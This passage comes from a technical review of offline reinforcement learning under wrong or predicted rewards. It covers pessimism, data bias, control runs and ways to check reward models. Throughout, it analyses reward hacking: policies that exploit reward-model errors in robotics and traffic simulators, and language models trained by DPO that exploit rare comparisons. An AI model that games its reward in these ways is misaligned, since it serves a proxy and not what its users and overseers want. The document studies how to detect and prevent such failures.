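| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
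| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

### A grid world with a key and lava

Li and colleagues explain the mechanism with a small grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, -1 for touching lava and -0.01 for every other step. The dataset contains 100 identical episodes that take the best route to the key and 400 identical episodes that run into lava. Recording stopped as soon as the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key stayed there until the 20 steps ran out.

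Cloning picks the most common action in each state, so it walked into the lava and got a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm from Jin and colleagues, reached the key and got the best possible return, 0.92, with the true rewards and with all three wrong versions.

The algorithm gives the lowest value to any state with no recorded actions. The lava square is such a state because every recorded episode that touched it ended there. Suppose this value is −10. With zero rewards, the lava route is worth −10 and the key route 0. With negated rewards, touching lava gives a reward of 1 and reaching the key gives −1, but the lava route is still worth only about −9, against about −0.9 for the key route. The key route still has the higher value because the penalty for reaching a state with no recorded actions outweighs the reward for touching lava.

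The example is easy because only one recorded route lasts the full 20 steps. If several did, the choice between them would depend on the rewards.

### Staying inside the data as a constraint

Li and colleagues use the term "survival instinct" for this tendency of pessimistic learners to favor policies that stay inside the data over the long term. Cloning lacks this tendency because it only copies recorded actions, which can lead to a state where the record stops. On the medium hopper data, the recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, and the cloned policy stayed up for 541. ATAC trained with zero rewards stayed up for almost the full 1,000.

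Standard theory does not predict good results from wrong labels. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, but that guarantee concerns the rewards in the dataset. Li and colleagues prove something different. Write r̃ for the possibly wrong training reward, and let c(s, a) be 1 if the state-action pair never occurs in the data distribution and 0 if it does. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then approximately solves

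maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

where V_r̃(π) is the expected discounted sum of the training rewards under policy π, and V_c(π) is the expected discounted number of steps outside the data. The algorithm contains no such constraint. It arises because a pessimistic learner has to do well even if the rewards outside the data are very low, which is equivalent to paying a large fine for every step outside.

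For a task of H steps with training rewards between −1 and 1, a penalty of 2H + 1 is large enough to make any run that leaves the data score lower than every run that stays within it. With 20 steps, the penalty is 41. A run that leaves the data even once totals at most 20 − 41 = −21, while the worst possible run that stays within it totals −20.

The proofs apply to ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not to IQL, CQL or the decision transformer. They also assume that the data cover what the best policy does, and they do not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays inside the data.

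### Positive data bias and length bias

Staying inside the data helps only if the policies that do so are good, a property Li and colleagues call positive data bias. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for a set of possible training rewards if, for every reward in the set, every policy that solves the constrained problem has a true return within ε of the best possible. A smaller ε therefore means a stronger bias.

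Together, the two parts give a bound on the learned policy's suboptimality:

suboptimality ≤ ε + a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism

The true reward doesn't have to be in the set, so the learner does well if either the labels are right or the data are strongly biased in its favour.

Expert data are one source of positive bias. If the best policy always takes the same action in a given state and produced all the data, a learned policy can stay within the data only by following it. But if the expert occasionally takes a bad action at random, the data include those bad actions too, and a learned policy could choose them every time without leaving the data.

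Another source is length bias, which exists when longer recorded episodes are closer to optimal. This happens if bad episodes end early, and it doesn't require a good behaviour policy. A hopper episode ends when the hopper falls, and in the medium hopper data an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. Every halfcheetah episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so those datasets have no length bias.

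### Where wrong rewards worked and where they failed

The ATAC scores in the table largely follow this pattern. Wrong rewards did not lower ATAC's scores on the medium hopper data, and lowered them very little on expert data. On the walker2d expert data, all five algorithms scored between 102 and 109 with every wrong reward.

The medium-replay datasets contain behaviour from many stages of training, so they include many ways to stay upright, some of them slow. ATAC still did much better than cloning on them, but negating the rewards halved its score. On halfcheetah, policies with wrong rewards scored about the same as cloning on the medium data and worse than cloning on the medium-expert data. Their medium-expert scores of 41 to 46 are close to what cloning gets from medium data alone, so they had probably lost most of the benefit of the expert half.

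For each Meta-World task, the team recorded 110 episodes from a scripted policy, 100 of them with added noise, and tested the trained policies on new goals. ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat behavior cloning. When inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded in 82% of runs with true rewards and 83% to 92% with wrong ones, compared with 58% for behavior cloning. But in the hand-insert task, ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with true rewards to 36% when all rewards were zero.

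The other algorithms varied more. IQL's success rate at inserting the peg fell from 60% to 11% when the rewards were negated. CQL opened a door in 82% of runs with true rewards and in 7% with zero rewards. The decision transformer performed almost the same whatever the rewards were, including on tasks where it nearly always failed.

### What the end of an episode gives away

The wrong-reward runs on hopper and walker2d differed from the ordinary runs in a second way. Li and colleagues removed the terminal transitions, the steps in which the robot falls. Otherwise the fall would be part of the data, and a policy could fall over without ever leaving it. To separate the two changes, they also removed the falls while keeping the true rewards. These are the scores on the medium walker2d data:

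| Algorithm | True rewards | True rewards, falls removed | Zero, falls removed | Negated, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 53.3 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 14.5 |

Once the falls were removed from the data, CQL collapsed as badly with true rewards as with wrong ones, so its collapse doesn't show that it is sensitive to wrong rewards. IQL did better with wrong rewards than with true rewards on the same data. Li and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable without terminal signals. Removing the falls made little difference to ATAC and PSPI, so their results are better evidence about the effect of rewards.

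In Meta-World, a terminal signal was added when the robot reached its goal, so the learner treats the goal as a state it can stay in forever. Failed episodes timed out after 500 steps. Li and colleagues point out that without the signal, all episodes would last 500 steps and the data would generally have no positive bias. The signal labels which episodes succeeded and when, so the policies had some information about success even without correct rewards.

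The team also used the true score to choose each algorithm's settings, separately for each dataset and each kind of reward. They picked the most pessimistic of ATAC's four settings on 11 of the 15 D4RL datasets with negated rewards, compared with 4 with true rewards. Someone with wrong rewards and no simulator would have to guess how much pessimism to use.

### Control runs before crediting a reward model

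Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as true ones, to separate what it gains by maximising return from what it gains by staying inside the data. The same controls can test a reward model:

1. Train a policy on the predicted rewards and measure its true return.
2. Set every reward to zero, including any true ones, and train again with the same algorithm, data and treatment of episode endings.
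3. Repeat with random rewards, and then with negated ones. If true rewards are missing, negate the predictions.
4. Give each control as many attempts at tuning as the main run.

Suppose a policy trained on predicted rewards scores 90, the better of the zero-reward and random-reward controls scores 80, and a policy trained on true rewards scores 100. The predicted rewards then add 10 points over the control, half of the 20 that true rewards add. The run with negated rewards is the wrong baseline here because it measures how much harm misleading rewards can do.

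A nonzero constant reward can be a poor control if episodes end early. The hopper's true reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step it stays up, about a third of what D4RL's expert earns. If the falls are still in the data, setting every reward to 1 supplies that bonus.

Li and colleagues turn the controls into an estimate of the data's bias:

estimated bias = best return / (best return − worst control return)

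If the best return is 100 and the worst control gets 80, the estimate is 100/(100 − 80) = 5. It falls to 2 if the worst control gets 50, and is infinite if the worst control matches the best return. With a score of 100 as the best return, the estimate from ATAC's controls is about 12 for hopper medium, 1.9 for hopper medium-replay and 1.7 for halfcheetah medium.

The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data. On the hopper expert data, ATAC's controls all scored above 110, so the estimate is infinite, while CQL's worst control scored 0.7, which gives an estimate of 1. The estimate may also be too high, because it uses the worst result from only three wrong rewards, while the formal definition uses the worst from a whole set. Computing it requires the policies' true returns, so a team with only a fixed dataset can't use it.

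### What the controls mean for published results

Many published tests of predicted rewards use the datasets on which these controls do well. *SR-Reward* (2025), for example, replaces the rewards in D4RL datasets with learned ones and compares the resulting policies with cloning. Beating cloning is not enough to show that a learned reward is good, because ATAC trained with zero rewards beat cloning by 41 points on the medium hopper data.

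A comparison with zero filling is also not enough to isolate the effect of the data, because zero filling keeps the true rewards on the labelled steps. For example, in Hu and colleagues' walker2d test with labelled data from a random policy and unlabelled data from an expert, zero filling gave the random steps higher rewards than the expert steps. Setting every reward to zero would remove that difference and show how much of the high score from penalised predictions came from having expert data.

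### Why wider data can raise the stakes

More varied data usually improve the best policy that an offline learner can find. But they also give the learner more ways to do the task badly while staying within the data, and only the rewards can rule those out. ATAC's hopper scores show both effects. Its score with true rewards rose from 84.8 on the medium data to 101.5 on the more varied medium-replay data, while its worst control score fell from 91.5 to 48.1.

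*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found a similar dependence in factory scheduling. A conservative learner did better with data from random schedules than with narrower data, because the random schedules showed what happens after many more choices. The reward at each step was the negative of any increase in the schedule's total length so far, so it matched the objective exactly. When the reward didn't match the objective, or the trajectories were incomplete, the advantage of random data shrank or reversed.

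When a large unlabelled archive is added to a small labelled set, crude reward labels may be enough if the archive holds only competent attempts at the same task. If it holds many kinds of behaviour, as Cabi's robot archive did, the policy depends much more on the reward model.

Li and colleagues also suggest choosing the data so that a policy only has to stay close to it to behave well. In 16 simulated safety tasks, they deleted every transition that incurred a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest with its ordinary rewards. The policy stayed within the cost limit in 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised safety algorithm on each task, trained on all the data. ATAC failed badly in the four tasks that involve circling, and the filter needed a cost label for every transition.

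### Benchmarks built to avoid the effect

Policies can score well on D4RL even when trained with wrong rewards, so several teams working on human comparisons have changed their test data since 2024. For this reason, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) recorded new Meta-World and DeepMind Control datasets for *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their main datasets are medium-replay datasets, which contain varied behavior.

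On this data, poor reward models produced poor policies. In a box-closing task, IQL succeeded in 93% of runs with true rewards and in 17% with a standard reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons. In Li and colleagues' data for the same task, IQL succeeded in 58% of runs with true rewards and in 54% with every reward set to zero. Both studies used the same task and learner, so whether rewards matter depends on how the data was collected rather than on the task alone.

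Better use of the comparisons then made a visible difference. Choi and colleagues inserted each new clip into a ranked list by comparing it with clips already there, then trained on all the pairs that the list implied. With 500 answers, the lists contained about 240 clips and yielded about 5,700 pairs. They also replaced the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the rewards themselves, which widens the gaps between good clips. With 1,000 answers, their method closed the box in 89% of runs. Even in the new data, the drawer-opening task leaves little room for a better reward model to improve results, because the standard one reached 96% and true rewards reached 100%.

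*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the random halfcheetah data in one of its tests. These data are suitable for testing predicted rewards if the learner is strong enough to benefit from accurate ones. In Li and colleagues' runs on these data, CQL scored 30.7 with true rewards and 1.0 with all rewards set to zero, while ATAC scored 2.2 with both.

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on DeepMind Control, Adroit and Meta-World tasks in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. On two walking-robot tasks, rewards learned from comparisons clustered in the middle of the scale, and policies based on them earned much less than policies based on true rewards. These policies came from a network pretrained without rewards, which produces a policy for any reward function it receives, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary pessimistic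 learners.

### When the bias runs against the user

Li and colleagues warn that a dataset's bias can also work against what the user wants, and that even correct rewards may then fail to produce the right behaviour. Suppose a robot's operators stop recording as soon as a task is done but let failed attempts run to the time limit. If nobody marks the successes as terminal, they look like episodes where the data ran out. A pessimistic learner may then prefer to wander around instead of finishing the task.

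Social bias in a record raises the same problem. If a hospital rarely gave one group of patients a certain treatment, the data contain almost no examples of that treatment for them. Relabelling the record with a fairer reward changes the values of the recorded decisions, but the missing treatment keeps its low value. Pessimism keeps a policy away from poorly covered actions even when their true value is high, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. Correcting the policy would require new data on the missing treatment.

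## How predicted rewards mislead a policy, and how to check

A reward model can be accurate on almost all the data and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose its predictions are 1.0 too high on 1% of the recorded transitions and exact on the rest, so its mean error is only 0.01. The true reward is 0 on that 1%, while half of the other transitions earn 0.9 and half earn 0. A policy that takes only the 0.9 transitions earns 0.9 per step, but the predicted reward for taking only the overestimated ones is 1.0 per step. A policy trained to maximize predicted reward will therefore take the overestimated transitions and earn a true reward of 0.

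This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy collects a lot of predicted reward and little true reward.

### From average error to lost return

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret (another name for suboptimality) if every state-action pair has some probability in the data. It also proves that for any fixed average error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

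A short argument gives a version of the guarantee. Let ε be the reward model's mean absolute error on the data, and p the share of the data that the rarest state-action pair makes up. No policy can visit a pair more than 1/p times as often as the data do, so the mean error along any policy's path is at most ε/p. Over a discounted run, that adds up to at most ε/(p(1 − γ)). The errors can flatter the chosen policy and also hide the best one, which doubles the bound:

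regret ≤ 2ε/(p(1 − γ))

With 10,000 equally common pairs and γ = 0.9, a mean error of 0.01 gives a bound of 2,000 on the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so this bound adds no information. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require a mean error under 0.000005. If some pair never occurs in the data, p is 0 and there is no guarantee.

A reward model with a small mean error can also make a bad policy look optimal. This can happen with any bad policy whose state-action pairs make up less than a fraction ε of the data. If the model gives all those pairs the maximum reward of 1 and is exact elsewhere, its mean error is below ε, but the bad policy gets the highest possible predicted return.

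In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues measured how large the gap can be. They trained reward models on about 52,000 simulated comparisons, then trained policies on the predicted rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success, predicted rewards | Success, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
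| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The error came from the reward model rather than policy training, since the model predicted a return of 45.0 for the spinning policy and only 3.4 for the policy trained on true rewards. In the feeding task's training data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance, so moving the spoon behind the person's head earned a higher predicted reward than feeding them.

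These policies learned by acting in a simulator and could move far from the data used to train the reward model. A pessimistic offline learner has less freedom to do this, so the same reward models might have harmed it less.

### What staying close to the data repairs

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove how much protection a policy gets from staying near a base policy, such as the behaviour policy. Let c be the correlation between predicted and true rewards over the base policy's state-action pairs. With each reward measured in its own standard deviations under the base policy,

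true gain ≥ (predicted gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²))/c

where "gain" is the improvement in average reward per step over the base policy. The χ² term measures how differently the two policies spend their time. For each pair, take the new policy's share of time divided by the base policy's share. Averaging this ratio over the new policy's visits and subtracting 1 gives χ².

In the opening example, c is 0.976. A policy that settles in the 1% has a χ² of 99, so its predicted gain of 1.21 comes with a penalty of 2.18. A policy that keeps to the transitions that earn 0.9 has a χ² of about 1, so its predicted gain of 0.99 comes with a penalty of 0.22. A learner that maximises predicted gain minus penalty correctly chooses the second policy.

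The theorem requires the new policy to visit only pairs that the base policy also visits. It also doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the right-hand side may be negative for every policy except the base policy. Setting the penalty correctly requires c, which nobody can calculate without true rewards.

It also matters whether the penalty compares actions or states, because small changes in actions can add up over a long run and take a policy to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in simulators, again with policies that learned by acting. In the traffic simulator, the flawed reward was average speed, and the unpenalised policy raised it by blocking motorway on-ramps. The table shows median true returns, in thousands for traffic and glucose, and values closer to zero are better.

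| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on different visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disasters, but in two of the three simulators only the penalty on visits improved on the base policy. In the pandemic task, even that penalty missed most of the possible improvement. The team also used true returns to choose each penalty's strength, which a user with only predicted rewards can't do. TD3+BC penalises differences in actions, so it may also fail to improve on the base policy, but these tests didn't include it.

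Fluri and colleagues show that penalties for leaving a reference policy don't remove the mismatch in general. One reason is that the common KL penalty grows slowly as actions become rarer in the data. For a single decision, always choosing an action that makes up a share p of the data incurs a penalty of log(1/p). If the mean error over the data is 0.01, the predicted reward can be wrong by 1 on an action with a 1% share, and by 100 on an action with a 0.01% share. The possible error is 100 times larger, but the penalty only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2. Clipping predictions to the range of possible rewards keeps the error from growing this way.

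### Reward hacking from a fixed set of comparisons

Chance alone can produce misleading rewards when some choices are rare in the data. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two ways this happens when a language model learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

In Type I reward hacking, a bad choice looks good. If response A is better than response C by a reward of 1, the Bradley-Terry formula still gives C a 27% chance of winning a comparison. If C wins and appears in no other comparison, there is no other data to lower its estimated value, so training can move a lot of probability to C. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a problem with three choices in which DPO and several related methods have at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds for any number of comparisons, even though most of the data cover the best choice.

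In Type II, a good choice looks bad. The initial model already favours the best response, but that response is rare in the data and loses its only comparison by chance. Training then makes a good model worse, and the same methods can lose more than 0.1.

Pessimism helps against Type I. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives a similar example. In it, a policy based on the best-fitting reward loses more than 0.1 on average, while the error of a pessimistic version goes to zero. But pessimism lowers the value of rare choices whether they are good or bad, so it can't correct Type II. Zero filling and large uncertainty penalties have the same limitation.

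Rashidinejad and Tian therefore propose two remedies. The first, POWER, chooses a policy that does well under the least favourable reward consistent with the comparisons, and adds a term that favours spreading probability over several responses. It solves the Type I example but still loses more than 0.2 in the Type II example. The second, dynamic labels, is added to POWER to address the Type II example. During training, each preference label moves gradually towards the value at which it would stop changing the model. For rare pairs, the label reaches that value before the model has changed much, so the model keeps its initial preference. The model still learns from common pairs as usual.

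The experiments used language models with 8 billion parameters. The table shows win rates in percent against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length. In the "Own responses" columns, the comparisons were between responses from the initial model, which was also stronger than the one used in the other columns.

| Method | Small set, existing data | Small set, own responses | Large set, existing data | Large set, own responses |
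|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER, dynamic labels | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

Dynamic labels added 2 to 4 points in every column. The improvement over DPO is harder to attribute to less reward hacking. SimPO, which like POWER adjusts for response length, achieved more than half of POWER's gain in the first column and beat POWER in the third. The benchmark measures response quality, which a method can improve without reducing reward hacking. The experiments also cover single responses, so they provide little evidence about errors that build up over a long run.

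### Errors in a learned world model

Some offline methods also learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state, and train the policy partly on steps it predicts. The policy can then exploit errors in the predicted states as well as in the predicted rewards. If the world model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through walls, the policy may plan a route through one.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, a world model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real dynamics do or rates them all equally. The same holds for reward functions. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are compared.

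The size of the mistake is bounded. Let δ be the largest error in the predicted next-state probabilities, measured by total variation distance, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. If one policy beats another by more than about δ/(1 − γ)² under the predicted dynamics, it cannot lose by more than that under the true dynamics. This bound is 100δ for γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ for γ = 0.99. A reward error of at most δ everywhere shifts a policy's return by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ and 100δ for the same values of γ, so long tasks are especially sensitive to errors in the dynamics.

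*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses comparisons between imagined runs to repair the world model. It trains several copies of the model and starts the runs mostly from states where the copies disagree. An annotator then picks the more realistic of two runs. The annotator must not be asked which run does the task better, because they might then prefer one that reaches the goal sooner by passing through a wall.

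Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula with each run's log-probability in place of its total reward. If the world model gives the realistic run a probability of 0.1 and the impossible one 0.3, the predicted chance that the annotator picks the realistic run is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25%. Training on the annotator's choice of the realistic run then raises its probability relative to that of the impossible one.

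In a 10 × 10 maze, RENEW used 1,600 comparisons to raise the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. The share reached 93.2% when the imagined runs started from random states. In a 20 × 20 maze, RENEW raised the share from 87.9% to 94.9%, compared with 93.2% for random starts. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, RENEW improved the pretrained model, while random starts made it worse.

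Without pretraining, it took about a million comparisons to train a dynamics model that matched or beat one trained on 1,000 real transitions. All the comparisons came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so it is unclear how well the method works with human annotators. Bhamidipaty and colleagues report prediction errors instead of policy returns, so it is also unclear how much a policy gains from the repair.

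### Correcting rewards with one expert demonstration

If the rewards themselves are suspect, a small amount of expert data can help to correct them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, propose reward gap minimisation (RGM), which adds a learned correction to every recorded reward. It alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy that is best under the corrected rewards, with a penalty for departing from the data.
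2. Change the corrections so that this policy spends its time in the same states and actions as the expert.

To compare the policy with the expert, RGM trains a classifier to tell expert transitions from those in the dataset. If the classifier gives a transition an 80% chance of coming from the dataset, the transition is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times as frequent under the expert as in the dataset. If it is twice as frequent under the policy as in the dataset, the policy visits it eight times as often as the expert does, so the transition's reward should fall.

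The team reversed the sign of half or all of the rewards in 12 D4RL datasets and gave RGM one expert trajectory per task. These are the average scores:

| Learner | True rewards | Half reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| CQL | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
| RGM | 54.1 | 52.0 | 41.9 |

RGM lost only about 2 points when half the rewards were wrong. When all the rewards were reversed, it scored little more than behaviour cloning, which averaged 39.5 without any rewards. With true rewards it did worse than the ordinary learners, so the correction lowers performance when the labels are already good. One trajectory was enough partly because these simulators are deterministic. Where the same action can have different results, a single demonstration shows only one of them.

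The collapse of the other learners seems to contradict *Survival Instinct*, which found that reversed rewards did little harm on some of the same datasets. Here, reversing all the rewards in the medium hopper data cut IQL's score from 66.2 to 35.5. The learners were different, but another likely reason for the discrepancy is that the earlier experiment removed the falls from the data. If the falls remain, reversed rewards penalize every upright step, so the best policy is to fall over as soon as possible.

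### Testing predictions on held-out rewards

Users can run several checks before trusting a policy trained on predicted rewards. The natural first check is to hold out some true rewards from training, compare them with the predictions, and report the result separately for each data source. All frames from an episode should go in the same set, either training or held-out, because neighbouring frames are so similar that a model that had memorised its training frames would otherwise look accurate.

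An average prediction error that differs between data sources is a warning sign. Predictions that are right on average for expert data but 0.3 too high for random data will pull the policy towards the random behaviour. If one source has no labels, someone has to label a random sample of it to measure its average error. Existing labels may not be representative, for instance if operators scored only the attempts that went well. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that estimates of a policy's value can be biased when the chance that data are missing depends on the missing values.

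Small samples easily miss rare errors. In the opening example, 100 random labels have a 37% chance of including none of the bad 1%, and 300 labels have a 5% chance. Held-out labels also can't reveal a mistake that the annotators make consistently.

### Checking the order as well as the error

Even small errors in predicted rewards can reverse the order of two similar actions. A ranking check tests whether the reward model ranks pairs of episodes the same way the true rewards or a person would. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for this agreement, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if 80 of 100 pairs are in the right order, the score is 0.6.

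A poor score within one source is a bad sign even if the overall score looks good. Suppose half the episodes come from an expert and half from a random policy, and the reward model only recognises the expert. It gets every mixed pair right and half of the others, for an accuracy of about 75%, but it can't help a policy improve on the expert.

The check needs enough data from the right source. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient predicted which reward functions would succeed only with a large enough set of comparisons. Its main experiments had collected at most 40 comparisons, which was probably too few. For language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on a general benchmark was negatively correlated with the gains of the resulting policies. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training data predicted those gains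 much better.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) prefers ranking trajectories to training a policy, because a ranking covers all trajectories instead of only those with the highest predicted reward. This helps when judging a reward function in general, but training pushes a policy towards the highest predictions, so a few mistakes there can outweigh many correctly ordered pairs lower down. The reward model that led to the spinning robot arm ordered 96.6% of test pairs correctly.

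### Comparing predicted and true returns

Comparing the total predicted reward with the total true reward for each fully labelled episode shows whether small errors accumulate. An error of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps.

The user can sort the episodes by predicted return and compare the true returns of the top tenth with those of the next tenth. If true returns level off or fall in the top tenth, a policy that pushes predicted return higher is likely to do worse. An average over all episodes would not show this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes the same point about mean rewards and compares whole distributions instead.

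Recorded episodes may contain too little of the behaviour that a new policy will repeat. If recorded arms hover above the shelf for only two steps, a reward model that predicts too high a reward for hovering barely changes the predicted returns of those episodes, but a new policy may hover for 200 steps.

### Looking at what the new policy values most

Learners tend to pick overrated actions, so a user can look for errors among the highest-rated transitions. After training, the user lists the recorded transitions with the highest predicted rewards and those with the highest Q-values, and watches the video around each one. In the opening example, a random sample of 100 transitions contains about one bad case, but the 100 with the highest predicted rewards are all bad.

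A list full of the same failure, such as an empty raised gripper, is a bad result. Plotting how the predicted reward changes with each input can then show the cause. Tien and colleagues used such plots to find that their model for a reaching task predicted higher reward when the vertical difference between the arm's tip and the target was larger.

This check finds behaviour that the model overrates, but not good behaviour that it underrates. To look for underrated behaviour, the user can list the steps with the lowest predicted rewards in successful episodes. Neither list can include states that the policy will reach for the first time when it runs.

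### Why the reward model can't grade its own policy

An estimate of the finished policy's return is unreliable if it uses the same predicted rewards as training. In the opening example, such an estimate gives the bad policy 1.0 per step, because it repeats the error that made the learner choose that policy. Even a perfect estimate of the predicted return would not match the true return.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes the resulting optimism and recommends using separate data for choosing the policy, training the model that evaluates it, and running the evaluation. A second reward model trained on fresh labels doesn't repeat the original's chance errors, but it can still share errors that come from the annotators or from information missing from the state.

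True rewards can correct the estimate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends a method that starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with observed errors. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over labelled steps of

prediction for the policy's action + w × (true reward − prediction for the recorded action)

where w is the policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's. If a policy always picks an action that makes up 1% of the data, w is 100 for that action and 0 for all others. With a predicted reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, the average correction is 0.01 × 100 × (0 − 1) = −1, which brings the estimate down from 1 to the correct value of 0.

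The correction works only with true rewards. Where predictions have replaced missing labels, the difference in the brackets is zero, so the estimate again relies on the reward model alone. The correction may also fail on the labels used to train the model, because the model's errors on them are artificially small. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) shows how to reuse those labels for certain neural reward models, but only for single decisions. Over longer episodes, the weights multiply across steps. If a policy is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take each of 20 recorded actions, that episode gets a weight of about a million and can dominate the estimate.

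### A small supervised trial

Running the policy a few times under supervision tests all parts of the method together, including in states outside the dataset. A person scores each run by the true standard and can stop it if it becomes dangerous. The behaviour policy should run under the same conditions, as should the best wrong-reward control if possible. The clearest sign of reward hacking is a policy with a higher predicted return than the behaviour policy but a lower true return.

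A small trial can't rule out rare failures. If all 20 runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. It also can't show how the policy will behave with objects or conditions that the trial left out.

Recordings from a failed trial are valuable training data, and they helped repair the delusions in Cabi's robot system. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that learns a correction to the existing reward from people's comparisons of the new policy's episodes with those of a reference policy. Training keeps the correction small where the reward already ranks a pair correctly, and where the ranking is wrong it mainly lowers the reward of the worse episode instead of raising that of the better one. In simulated tests, the method needed far fewer comparisons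 than learning a reward from scratch.

Pessimism in offline training may not protect a policy that is later trained on live experience with the same reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that language models with more conservative offline training hacked the reward more in later online training. The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward model's training data. However, in the paper's own measurements, the distance from those data fell slightly as conservatism increased, from about 0.175 to 0.163, so the cause remains unclear.
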